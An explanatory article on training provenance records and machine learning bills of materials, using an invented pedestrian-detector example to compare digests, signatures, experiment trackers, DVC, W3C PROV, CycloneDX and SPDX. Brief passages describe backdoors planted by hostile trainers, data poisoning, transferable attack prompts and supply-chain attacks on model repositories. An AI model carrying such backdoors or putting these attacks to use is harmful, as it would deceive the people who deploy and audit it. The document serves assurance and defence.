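# Training provenance records and machine learning bills of materials as assurance evidence

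## What a training record is for

A training record describes how someone produced a machine learning model, including the data, code, settings, software and hardware they used and the steps they followed. Developers keep these records so they can repeat a run or find out why a new model is worse than the previous one. Buyers, auditors and certification bodies want them because they have to decide whether to rely on a finished model, and they can tell little about how it was made from the file of numbers they receive.

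A training program starts with a set of numbers, the model's weights. It passes examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, then repeats this many thousands of times. One complete execution of the program is a training run. The resulting file contains no list of the examples and no copy of the program. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) includes where, how and on what data a model was trained among the details that are "rarely visible from the model itself".

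Model weights keep some traces of their history. Most developers start with a base model that somebody else has trained on a large general dataset, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller dataset for their own task. The resulting "child" model stays measurably similar to its "parent". *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compared only the outputs of more than 600 models and found 80 to 90% of the true derivations, with 5 to 10% of its positive findings wrong. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used the weights and correctly identified which model was the parent in 95.3% of parent-child decisions across 176 models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) attempted the harder task of rebuilding whole family trees from the probabilities that models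 assign to given texts. It picked the correct parent 74% of the time when those texts were the fine-tuning examples, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models.

These methods are useful to a buyer who has no training record, but they recover a model's parentage and leave the dataset version, settings and software unknown. The tree-building method also assumes that the verifier knows the original ancestor, has every intermediate model and knows which tasks the developers fine-tuned on. Ogawa and colleagues suggest finding the tasks in training records or detailed model cards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats "What model is this?" as a research question.

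In practice, people depend on what the developer chooses to write down. In March 2026 the code editor company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers learned this through a leak, when a developer worked it out within hours from a model name in the service's network traffic, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reported that a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss", and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) does name the base model. The licence seems to have been in order, since Willison (2026) reproduces a statement from Kimi that describes an authorized commercial partnership.

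A model's ancestry has practical consequences. Ogawa and colleagues mention a company that pays an outside firm for fine-tuning and wants to know whether it received a derivative of the model it specified. They also mention licence terms that apply to a base model's derivatives and to models derived from those. Models also inherit weaknesses, since attack prompts tuned against a parent work better on its descendants than prompts tuned against unrelated models do.

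A training record is useful to a buyer even when a model does well in tests, because it covers some of what tests miss. If test images were also in the training data, the test score is too high, and nobody can check for the overlap without knowing what the training data were. A hostile trainer can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the trainer chose. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites earlier work in which a backdoored model passed standard validation. A record will not expose the backdoor, but an investigator can learn from it who had the opportunity to plant one.

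### An invented example: the pedestrian detector

Suppose a supplier sells a pedestrian detector to a maker of electric delivery vans. The supplier built it by fine-tuning a public base model, which finds objects in photographs, on 120,000 street images in which annotators had drawn a box around every pedestrian. Both companies and every value below are invented.

| Item | Entry in the training record | What the item is |
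|---|---|---|
| Base model | public object detector, release 2.0 | the weights at the start of the run |
| Dataset | street-scenes, version 3.2, 120,000 labelled images | the examples |
| Code commit | 9f4c2e1 | one exact state of the training program in its version-control system |
| Configuration file | finetune.yaml: learning rate 0.0005, batch size 64, 30 passes, random seed 17 | the settings |
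| Container image | ped-train, May 2026 build | a package holding the system libraries, the training framework and other software |
| GPU type | four NVIDIA A100, 80 GB | the processors that did the arithmetic |
| Weights file | detector.safetensors, 168 MB | the result: 42 million weights of four bytes each |

The settings in the configuration file are hyperparameters, which the developer fixes before the run. The run then produces the weights. With a batch size of 64 images per adjustment, one pass through the dataset takes 1,875 adjustments, and thirty passes take 56,250. Halving the batch size doubles that count and produces different weights from the same data.

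The container image holds mostly software that the supplier did not write. Software that other software needs in order to run is called a dependency, and dependencies have their own dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and counted 4,664 direct dependencies, which pulled in 11,508 packages altogether. The usual answer to the same problem in ordinary software is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. The idea comes from manufacturing. According to *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration formalised it for software in 2018. An ML-BOM extends the list to models and datasets.

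How an entry got into the record matters as much as its content. If an engineer types "version 3.2" from memory a week after the run, the version is a declared field; if the training software records the version as it opens the files, it is an observed field. Model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany most public models, consist largely of declared fields, and Vandendriessche and colleagues class them as self-declared statements because they lack any cryptographic or outside check.

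### What a matching digest proves

Somebody can change the files behind a name like "version 3.2" without changing the name, whereas a digest identifies the exact content. A digest is a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from every byte of a file. The common function SHA-256 always yields 256 bits, written as 64 characters from 0–9 and a–f. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) has added a digest for each component to its minimum contents for an SBOM.

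A real pair shows how the comparison works. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) lists the SHA-256 digests of two malicious files. Both have the name loader.py, and they do nearly the same thing:

```
6db01158b044f178c45754666e2cbc0365f394e953fbf99ec34aa5304d5b79b1
6d5b1b7b9b95f2074094632e3962dc21432c2b7dccfbbe2c7d61f724ffcfea7c
```

The two lines agree in 7 of 64 positions, and two random strings would agree in about 4. The digests show no visible resemblance even though what was hashed is nearly identical in function, which is what designers of hash functions aim for. The first two characters happen to match, so comparing only the beginning of a digest is risky, and the comparison has to cover all 64 characters.

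The van maker can compute the digest of the weights file it received and compare it with the one in the supplier's record. If all 64 characters match, the two files are identical. The chance of an unrelated file matching by accident is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷. If even one character differs, the files differ, but the van maker cannot tell from this whether the difference is malicious. For example, saving the same weights again with a new comment in the file's header would change the digest but not the detector's behaviour.

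Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a digest authenticates a file but provides no information about the process that produced it. The check also depends on where the reference digest came from, because someone able to replace the weights file on the supplier's website can probably replace the digest printed next to it.

Digital signatures let people detect a swapped file. The supplier computes a signature from the file's digest and a secret number, the private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a different file. A model signature covers the digests of all the model's files. An attestation is a signed statement with more content, for instance that a given training platform, the service that ran the job, produced the weights file with one digest from the dataset with another. Vandendriessche and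 colleagues built a prototype platform that issues such statements for every job it runs. The signature protects the statement from alteration, but whether the statement was true when signed depends on what the signer could observe.

### Four claims that people run together

When a vendor advertises "verified provenance", the phrase can cover four claims: that two files are the same (identity), that a particular party issued the file (origin), that stated steps turned stated inputs into the file (process), and that those inputs and steps were good enough for the intended use (adequacy). People regularly take evidence for one claim as evidence for the next, and there are real cases of each mistake.

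The first loader.py listed above came from an attack in which users could verify the files' identity, but the claimed origin was false. In May 2026 an impostor opened a repository on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under a name close to that of a genuine OpenAI release, and copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thinks the attackers inflated that figure. A user who checked the downloaded files against digests from the same repository would have found a match, because these were the files the impostor had posted, even though OpenAI had nothing to do with them.

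An attestation can correctly identify where a package came from even when the process that produced it was compromised. In December 2024, attackers got malicious code into releases of Ultralytics, a Python computer vision library that the detector's own training code might plausibly import. PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages, describes the attack in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). The releases went out through the project's own automated publishing workflow, so their attestations correctly identified that workflow even though the contents were not what the maintainers had written. PyPI still found the attestations useful because they narrowed the search to the source code or the build, and because their absence exposed a second batch that the attackers had published with an old credential. A larger attack in May 2026 followed the same pattern, with 84 compromised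 package files in its first wave. SLSA is a framework that grades how well a software build resists tampering, and its *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) concedes that nobody could have told the attestations on those files from genuine ones.

A suspicious user of ordinary software can sometimes rebuild the package from source and compare digests. The van maker cannot check the model this way. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines give different weights, because the processors do not always add numbers in the same order and the small rounding differences grow over millions of steps. If the van maker repeated the supplier's run, the weights would not match even if every line of the record were true.

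A training record can be true in every line even when the data is inadequate. Suppose that only 1,800 of the 120,000 images in version 3.2, or 1.5%, show streets at night, and that the vans deliver until ten in the evening. Process then holds but adequacy fails, and no digest or signature will reveal the problem. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that their own platform does not examine quality or intent, so poisoned or biased data in a valid format will pass. The best-known real case is LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified over a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in it. A training record that listed LAION-5B with its correct digest would have been accurate throughout. It would also have been useful afterwards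 because, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount, no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could automate the withdrawal of those models.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, argues that even exact knowledge of the training data is not enough to determine how a model will behave, because the training procedure and computing environment also shape its behavior. It also argues that no generally effective method exists for finding backdoors in the weights. Under SLSA, provenance records what happened, and a separate policy is needed to determine whether that was good enough.

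For a system that can hurt people, developers should answer that second question in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The van maker's might start with the claim that the van brakes in time for a pedestrian under given conditions. That claim would rest on another about how often the detector misses someone, which would be supported by test results and an analysis of the training images. The training record supports this evidence. The analyst uses it to identify which 120,000 images to examine, and the assessor uses it to identify which weights file the tests should have used. The record also lists the software used for training. Whether anyone may rely on that software is a matter for tool qualification, the evidence some safety standards require about development tools.

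Finally, evidence of adequacy may apply to a different model from the one in the vehicle. Suppose the supplier adds 30,000 night images, retrains the model, and passes every test. An engineer at the van maker then converts the weights to a lower numerical precision so that the detector runs fast enough on the van's small processor, but keeps the old file name. Cesarano and Monperrus note that people often refer to such converted files as though they were the original. The safety case then covers a different file from the one the van is running, and the quickest way to find that out is to compare the two files' digests.

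## Recording a training run: data, code, settings, hardware and dependencies

The seven entries in the invented pedestrian detector's training record identify the main pieces of the run, but an engineer who tried to repeat it from them would have to guess at a good deal, such as how the supplier chose the 120,000 images. How much more the supplier should store depends on what the record is for. A few searchable labels are enough to find a past run among hundreds. Repeating a run requires every input and setting, and proving to an outsider what happened also requires some assurance that nobody has altered the entries or left any out.

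### What to capture

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, drew up a broad inventory, from data sources and annotation methods to hardware and the roles of the people involved. Most items on such a list are included because omitting them causes a specific problem.

Suppose the supplier began with 400,000 frames from dashboard cameras, and a filtering script removed the darkest ones because many were blurred. This could explain why only 1,800 images in version 3.2 show streets at night. If the record covers only the finished dataset, an analyst can see the shortage but cannot tell whether few frames were recorded at night or the script removed them. If the script removed them, the supplier can change one line and run it again, provided it kept the raw frames and the filtering code. It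 also needs digests of the processed images to detect unintended changes, since a newer version of an image library may resize the same frame slightly differently.

The record should list which files the supplier used for training, which for choosing settings (validation) and which for the final test. An analyst can then check for overlap between the training and test images, which inflates the test score. Near-copies also count as overlap. For example, video frames taken a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, and a random split spreads them across both sets.

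Annotators work from written instructions, for example on whether to draw a box around a cyclist or a person behind a shop window. If the supplier loses these instructions, an assessor who finds that the detector misses cyclists cannot tell whether training failed or the labels never included cyclists. The annotators of the 30,000 extra night images might also follow different rules, and the two parts of the dataset would then be labelled inconsistently.

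A commit identifies the code reliably only if the engineer committed every change before starting the run. If the engineer edits one line and launches the program without committing, the record points to a different version from the one that ran. *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a guide from Harvard's Kempner Institute, therefore advises users to commit first. Alternatively, the engineer can store the uncommitted changes as a patch, but `git diff` skips new files that have not yet been added to the repository. The record should also hold the full 40-character commit identifier rather than a seven-character abbreviation such as 9f4c2e1. Seven characters allow only about 268 million values, so somebody could deliberately produce another commit with the same abbreviation.

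The configuration file has a similar weakness because it lists only four settings, and the training framework fills in many others from defaults that may change in the next version. An engineer can also override a value on the command line. It is therefore safer to record every value in force when training began. The base model needs a digest as well as a name. If researchers later find a backdoor in one of the files published as "release 2.0", the supplier can use the digest to check whether it used that file.

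A random seed is the starting number for a generator of random-looking numbers. It determines the order of the images and the starting values of any new weights. Python, the numerical library NumPy and the training framework PyTorch each have their own generator, and the Kempner Institute's sample code seeds all of them. If the supplier's program seeds only one of them with 17, the others may start differently on each run. Nobody could then work out, for example, which 64 images the program was processing when the error jumped.

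A training record needs the exact version of each software package. A handwritten requirement such as "PyTorch 2 or later" fits many releases, whereas a lock file pins one version of every package, including indirect dependencies. After an attack like the one on Ultralytics, the supplier would need these versions to find out which models it had trained with a malicious release. A list made before the run can still miss packages that the program loads later, so Radanliev and colleagues' software first lists the installed packages and then monitors what the program loads as it runs.

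The container image holds most of this software, and its entry needs a digest too. The GPU driver is normally installed on the host machine, outside the image, so it needs its own entry.

The type and number of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) affect how a model is trained as well as how fast. The pedestrian detector's batch size of 64 is a total over four GPUs, so each GPU handles 16 images at a time. Other training programs treat the same setting as a number per GPU. On four GPUs, such a program would use batches of 256 and make about 14,000 adjustments instead of 56,250. To tell how the model was trained, a reader therefore needs to know the number of GPUs and how the program divides the work, as well as the batch size.

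Training programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate points. If the supplier ships the checkpoint from pass 24 because it scored best, a record that says "30 passes" is wrong for the file the van maker received. The record should identify the shipped checkpoint and the images used to choose it. If the supplier chose it by its score on the test set, that score is no longer an independent measurement.

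Checkpoints also let a run continue after a crash. Suppose the job crashes and the engineer restarts it from the checkpoint at adjustment 31,000, a little over halfway through the seventeenth pass. If the program begins that pass again with a fresh shuffle, the detector trains on 64,000 of the images one more time than the configuration implies. Manual changes can also make a run differ from its configuration. If an engineer sees the error level off and halves the learning rate by hand at pass 20, the value of 0.0005 in the configuration file is no longer correct for the rest of the run. Few tools record the reason for such a change, so the engineer has to write it down.

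There is no settled rule for how detailed a training record should be. Safronov and colleagues leave open how much detail their own design should record about checkpoints, training subsets and changing configurations.

### How experiment trackers work

An experiment tracker consists of a database of training runs and a small library that the training program calls. Each run gets an identifier, and the library sends entries to the tracking server during the run. MLflow is an open-source tracker, and Weights & Biases (W&B) is a commercial one.

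If the engineer adds one line, `mlflow.autolog()`, before the training code, MLflow stores settings, measurements and the trained model whenever the program calls the training function of a supported library. W&B starts recording when the program calls `wandb.init`, but the engineer has to specify more of what it records.

| Entry | MLflow with automatic logging | W&B |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | automatic for supported libraries | call in the code |
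| Error and accuracy during training | automatic for supported libraries | call in the code |
| Dataset | automatic for some libraries, otherwise a call | call in the code |
| Git commit | automatic | automatic inside a Git folder |
| Package versions | automatic | automatic once the user turns on code saving |
| Labelling instructions, reasons for manual changes | a person has to add them | a person has to add them |

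W&B also stores the program's console output and the load on each GPU without any further call. Code saving adds a patch with the uncommitted changes, but it is off by default, and according to the Kempner Institute an administrator has to enable it. W&B's documentation is inconsistent about whether the Git commit is recorded automatically. *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* describes this as automatic for any program that runs inside a Git folder, while the page on logging lists the commit among the entries that need code saving. Users should therefore check that the commit was recorded.

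Automatic logging has gaps that are easy to miss. For PyTorch, MLflow automatically logs only programs that use PyTorch Lightning, an add-on that supplies the training loop, so an engineer who wrote the loop by hand must add logging calls. Even with Lightning, MLflow omits settings of the training function that the engineer left at their defaults. If a program uses several optimizers (the routines that adjust the weights), MLflow logs the settings of only one.

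A field logged by a call in the code may still be declared rather than observed. If the program passes the tracker the same variable it trains with, the entry is effectively automatic. In the Kempner Institute's sample code, however, the engineer types the dataset version, "v3", into the call as text. This is a declared field, but it appears in the same list as the observed ones, so a reader may not notice the difference.

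Trackers usually store little or none of the training data. An MLflow dataset entry contains a name, a digest, the location of the original, a label for training, validation or testing, and sometimes a summary such as the number of rows. W&B uploads files on request, but for large datasets the Kempner Institute recommends a reference, which holds only details such as the path and a digest. The files stay on the cluster or in cloud storage. If an administrator later clears that storage, the supplier has a correct digest for data that no longer exists.

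MLflow computes the digest from the content of standard datasets, from a sample of rows in large evaluation datasets, and from only the name, source and column layout of datasets that the user registers without loading them. If the supplier registered street-scenes in that last way, somebody could replace every image without changing the digest. The digest in MLflow's example is eight characters long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. That is enough to tell one team's datasets apart, but few enough for a computer to search for a second dataset with the same digest.

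### How a short text file stands for a large dataset

The supplier could avoid these weaknesses by versioning the images as carefully as the code. Git keeps old versions of every file in a repository, which suits text but becomes unwieldy with many gigabytes of images. DVC (Data Version Control) works alongside Git and handles the large files. Aviation researchers have used it for a runway sign classifier.

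DVC's *Internal Directories and Files* describes how DVC stores data. When an engineer adds a folder, DVC computes a digest of each file and puts the files in a cache that Git ignores, leaving links in their place. The digest determines each file's location in the cache, so DVC stores identical files only once. DVC then writes a short text file containing the folder's path and digest, which the engineer commits to Git. Anyone who later checks out that commit gets the text file, and DVC uses the folder's digest to fetch the matching files.

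A folder has no bytes of its own to hash, so DVC lists its files with their digests and then hashes the list. Here is the result for a version of street-scenes with only four files, using invented digests cut to six characters.

```
7b20d5   digest of the list below
├── a41f07   day/0001.jpg
├── 5c9be2   day/0002.jpg
├── e07d33   night/0001.jpg
└── 18fa6c   labels.json
```

The text file in Git then needs only these lines:

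```
outs:
- md5: 7b20d5.dir
  path: street-scenes
```

If an annotator moves one box in labels.json, the file's digest changes, say to 93c4e8. This changes the fourth line of the list, so the list's digest changes too, perhaps to d6015f, and no longer matches the line in Git. Comparing the old list with the new one shows which file changed. Renaming an image doesn't change its digest, because DVC computes it from the contents alone, but the list contains the new name and so gets a new digest. With 120,000 images the list grows to several megabytes, but the text file in Git stays as short as before.

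An auditor who wants to check a single image against the top digest needs the whole list of digests. A Merkle tree avoids this by adding levels. The supplier hashes the first two digests together, hashes the last two together, and then hashes the two results to get the top digest. To show that night/0001.jpg belongs to the dataset, the supplier sends the image, the digest of labels.json and the combined digest of the two day images. The auditor recomputes the top digest from these and compares it with the recorded one. For 120,000 files, the supplier needs to send only 17 digests with the image, because 17 rounds of pairing can cover up to 2¹⁷, or 131,072, files. Radanliev and colleagues use a Merkle tree to tie the outputs of an analysis to its record.

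DVC usually computes its digests with MD5, an older hash function. Cryptographers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 digest. This hardly matters for detecting accidental changes, but a dishonest supplier could prepare two such files, train on one and show the auditor the other. A record for outsiders should therefore use SHA-256 or a comparably strong hash function.

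### Drawing the history as a graph

A tracker run, a Git commit and a DVC file each record part of the detector's history, and other companies hold further parts. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a common vocabulary for connecting such records. Its *PROV-DM* defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the terms. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a weights file. An activity happens over time, uses entities and generates new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity.

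In the drawing below, round brackets mark entities, square brackets mark activities and curly brackets mark agents. The arrows follow PROV's convention of pointing backward in time.

```
(detector.safetensors)
└─ wasGeneratedBy → [fine-tuning run, May 2026]
   ├─ wasAssociatedWith → {engineer}
   │                      └─ actedOnBehalfOf → {supplier}
   ├─ used → (public object detector 2.0)
   ├─ used → (training code, commit 9f4c2e1)
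   ├─ used → (finetune.yaml)
   └─ used → (street-scenes 3.2)
      └─ wasGeneratedBy → [labelling]
         ├─ wasAssociatedWith → {annotation firm}
         │                      plan: labelling instructions
         └─ used → (filtered images)
            └─ wasGeneratedBy → [filtering]
               ├─ used → (filtering script)
               └─ used → (raw camera frames)
```

The labelling instructions appear as a plan, PROV's term for a procedure that agents followed. A "used" link can also carry a role, so the same folder of images can be training data in one activity and test data in another. When the supplier adds the night images, the result is a new entity that PROV can mark as a revision of version 3.2, and the existing detector's links stay the same.

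The graph is most useful for questions that involve several records. If a court orders the supplier to delete frames from one camera, software can follow the links in reverse, from the raw frames through the filtered images and the dataset to every weights file derived from them. No software traced the links from LAION-5B to the models trained on it in this way.

PROV can also show who supplied each statement. In Gil and Miles's example, a blogger investigates a newspaper chart, and the history combines statements from the blogger, the newspaper, the chart's maker and a government agency, each with its own prefix. The van maker could use prefixes in the same way to see that the annotation firm described the labelling and the supplier described the training. However, anyone can write any prefix, so a prefix doesn't prove who made a statement.

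### Finding a run, rerunning it and proving it

An editable record makes a past run easier to find. A month after training, an engineer may want to tag the run "shipped to van maker" or correct a mistyped dataset version. W&B lets users change a run's configuration entries, name, tags and notes after it has finished.

Rerunning a training run has stricter requirements, which the tools also meet well. The Kempner Institute's procedure is to check out the recorded commit, rebuild the software environment from the saved dependency file, download the exact versions of the data and checkpoints, set the same seed and launch with the same configuration. Even with a fixed seed, an identical record may not produce identical weights, because the result can also change with the GPU model, the library versions and the number of processes.

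DVC logs earlier runs, and when the inputs, settings and command all match a logged run, its command for reproducing a result can reuse the stored output without training again. This reuse is based on the assumption that the command always gives the same result. A supplier might therefore appear to reproduce the detector in seconds, with perfectly matching digests, when DVC has only retrieved the old file.

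The people who keep a training record may want it to make the run look better than it was, so an outsider has to consider what they could change. MLflow's *REST API*, the reference for the commands its server accepts, shows that users cannot change a hyperparameter once it has been logged and that new measurements never overwrite old ones. But after a run has finished, users can replace or delete its tags, including the tag for the person who ran it. They can also change the run's name, status and end time, or mark the whole run for deletion.

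The program that creates the run also supplies the start time and the time of each measurement, so the protected entries are weaker evidence than they seem. Without doing any training, an engineer could create a new run with last month's date and whatever settings and measurements look best, then delete the original.

W&B has a preview feature called rewind that cuts off a run's history at a chosen step and continues the run from there under the same identifier. The original is kept as an archived run linked from the new one, so a careful reader can find the change. An outside auditor may see less than the team does, because W&B hides the commit and the command from external users even in public projects.

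The supplier can leave runs out of the record without editing it. It might train the detector twenty times with different seeds, switch the tracker on for only some of the runs and show the van maker the best result. Every entry for that run would be true, but the van maker would not learn that it was the best of twenty, or how badly the others did. Safronov and colleagues similarly write that DVC and MLflow support lineage tracking but "do not enforce verifiable trust mechanisms" across the development process.

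The supplier can narrow the gap with little effort. When the run ends, it can export the record, compute a SHA-256 digest of the export and send the digest to the van maker the same day. Comparing the export with that digest would then reveal any later change. The van maker would still depend on the supplier's honesty and care on that day, unless someone other than the supplier's engineers writes the record, as when an independent training platform issues an attestation.

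## Bill of materials formats for models and datasets

Exports from experiment trackers are awkward for a customer to use as evidence because different trackers use different layouts. If the van maker buys models from five suppliers who use five different trackers, its software needs five separate readers. A bill of materials format fixes the name and position of each entry, so one program can read the files from every supplier. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for ordinary software, now also cover models and datasets.

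CycloneDX is a project of the OWASP Foundation, a non-profit organisation for software security, and SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) belongs to the Linux Foundation. The two formats do much the same job, but companies often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities, according to Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*. A company can produce both formats from a single record, and JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial product that does this.

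CycloneDX has covered models since version 1.5, released in June 2023. The current version is 1.7, from October 2025, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) makes it an international standard. CycloneDX has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expects Ecma to approve it in December. SPDX added models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024, and its current stable version is 3.0.1. SPDX (2026) published a first release candidate of version 3.1 for testing in January and warned that some features may change.

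### CycloneDX

In a CycloneDX file, each part of a product is a component with a type, such as library, container or device. A model has the type `machine-learning-model`. When a model is the main subject of the file, its component goes at the top, and CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* calls the file an ML-BOM. A published model usually consists of several files, which the supplier can list as components inside the model's component. The supplier can also state whether the list is complete. Without that statement, a reader who finds no configuration file listed can't tell whether the model has none or the supplier left it out.

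The model's component can contain a model card object, which records the learning approach, task, architecture and datasets, the test results, and what CycloneDX calls considerations, such as intended users, known limitations and energy use. The supplier can describe a dataset briefly inside the model card or give it a separate component. The separate component is the preferred option in CycloneDX for most security and compliance work, because it can record the dataset's own history.

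An ML-BOM lists a model's ancestors in a part called the pedigree. If Cursor had published an ML-BOM for Composer 2 with an accurate pedigree, customers would have found Kimi K2.5 there. In an example from CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards*, the pedigree of a speech model links to the ancestor's own model card and training description, so a reader can go back another generation. The guide's example for a fine-tuned Llama model is weaker because it names the ancestor without a commit or digest, so a reader couldn't tell which version of the ancestor's repository the developer had used.

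In a CycloneDX file, the formulation describes how someone made the product. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to MBOM* (manufacturing bill of materials) explains that a formula contains workflows, a workflow contains tasks, and a task contains steps, which can include the exact commands. A file can hold a declared formulation, for people who want to repeat the process, and an observed one, which records the actions that took place. The task types include "clone", "build" and "deploy" but not "train", because CycloneDX designed them around ordinary software.

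The supplier can put the formulation in a separate file and link to it from the main one. The van maker then gets the list of components while the supplier keeps its training method confidential. The link can include a digest of the separate file, so an auditor who later asks to see the training steps can check that the supplier has not changed them since delivery.

Here is a short CycloneDX file for the pedestrian detector, with its formulation included and its digest cut to six characters.

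```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": { "component": {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "pedestrian-detector",
    "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c41d7e" } ],
    "pedigree": { "ancestors": [ {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "public object detector", "version": "2.0" } ] },
    "modelCard": {
      "modelParameters": {
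        "approach": { "type": "supervised" },
        "task": "object detection",
        "datasets": [ { "ref": "street-scenes-3.2" } ] },
      "properties": [ {
        "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:learning_rate",
        "value": "0.0005" } ] } } },
  "components": [ {
    "type": "data",
    "bom-ref": "street-scenes-3.2",
    "name": "street-scenes", "version": "3.2",
    "data": [ { "type": "dataset", "classification": "private" } ] } ],
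  "formulation": [ {
    "components": [
      { "type": "container", "name": "ped-train" },
      { "type": "device", "name": "NVIDIA A100, 80 GB",
        "description": "four used" } ],
    "workflows": [ {
      "bom-ref": "fine-tuning", "uid": "run-0512",
      "taskTypes": [ "other" ],
      "steps": [ { "commands": [
        { "executed": "python train.py --config finetune.yaml" } ] } ] } ] } ]
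}
```

The `ref` entry in the model card points to the dataset's component further down. The number of GPUs, which affects the batch size in some training programs, appears only as text in a description.

### SPDX

An SPDX file is a graph, much like the PROV drawing of the detector's history. Its nodes are elements such as packages, files and people, and typed relationships connect them. SPDX divides its vocabulary into profiles for different subjects. The AI profile adds a package type for models and AI systems, and the Dataset profile adds one for datasets. Both build on the ordinary software package, so a model has a version, a supplier and a download location, as a library does.

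The `trainedOn` relationship connects a model to its training data, and `testedOn` connects it to its test data. The fragment below is based on an example from the SPDX AI Working Group. It omits versions, dates, licences, the file's author, and the elements for the base model and the test images.

```
"@graph": [
  { "type": "ai_AIPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:detector",
    "name": "pedestrian-detector",
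    "verifiedUsing": [ { "type": "Hash",
      "algorithm": "sha256", "hashValue": "c41d7e" } ],
    "ai_hyperparameter": [ { "type": "DictionaryEntry",
      "key": "learning_rate", "value": "0.0005" } ],
    "ai_informationAboutTraining":
      "Fine-tuned for 30 passes on four A100 GPUs" },
  { "type": "dataset_DatasetPackage",
    "spdxId": "urn:example:street-scenes-3.2",
    "name": "street-scenes",
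    "dataset_datasetType": [ "image" ],
    "dataset_knownBias": [ "1.5% of images show streets at night" ] },
  { "type": "Relationship",
    "from": "urn:example:detector",
    "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
    "to": [ "urn:example:street-scenes-3.2" ] },
  { "type": "Relationship",
    "from": "urn:example:detector",
    "relationshipType": "testedOn",
    "to": [ "urn:example:street-scenes-test" ] },
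  { "type": "Relationship",
    "from": "urn:example:detector",
    "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
    "to": [ "urn:example:public-object-detector-2.0" ] }
]
```

The separate relationships help an auditor check for overlap between training and test images. A program can follow each kind of link, collect the files and compare them. CycloneDX's model card lists all the datasets together, so the program would have to infer their roles from names and descriptions or look for them in the formulation. Neither format has a standard label for validation images, which the supplier used to choose settings.

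SPDX 3.1 will cover physical systems more fully. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, counts 76 relationship types in the release candidate, up from 59, and lists new profiles that include hardware and safety.

### The two formats field by field

| Item | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | one list of datasets, described in place or as components | dataset packages with `trainedOn` and `testedOn` links |
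| Hyperparameters | free name-value pairs | free name-value pairs |
| Training hardware | device components in the formulation | no dedicated field in the AI profile |
| Energy use | kilowatt-hours by activity, energy source, carbon dioxide | amount and unit for training, fine-tuning and use |
| Training steps | workflows, tasks, steps and commands | one text field, or the Build profile |
| Base model | ancestor in the pedigree | `descendantOf` link |
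| Signature | can be part of the file | kept outside the file |

SPDX and CycloneDX can both record hyperparameters, but neither standardizes their names. One supplier may write "learning_rate" and another "lr", so a search for one will miss the other. The values are also text. SPDX's *hyperparameter* defines each entry as a key and a value, and the working group's example gives "epoch" the value "100". CycloneDX reserves a prefix for hyperparameter names, but its example under that prefix lists design choices such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, and doesn't include a learning rate.

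Training hardware is the clearest gap in SPDX 3.0.1. Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners about what a bill of materials should contain, and some named hardware. The study matches that request to SPDX's fields for energy consumption and for sensors (the devices that collected the data). For a detector trained on street images, an assessor could learn from these fields which camera took the images but not which GPUs trained the detector.

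SPDX's Build profile is a better place to record training steps than its AI profile. SPDX designed the Build profile for software builds, and its documentation lists fields for the parameters, start and end times, environment variables and the configuration file's digest. A supplier could treat the training run as a build and record finetune.yaml and its digest there. A buyer's software would have to be set up to check the Build profile, since another supplier might put everything in the AI profile's text field.

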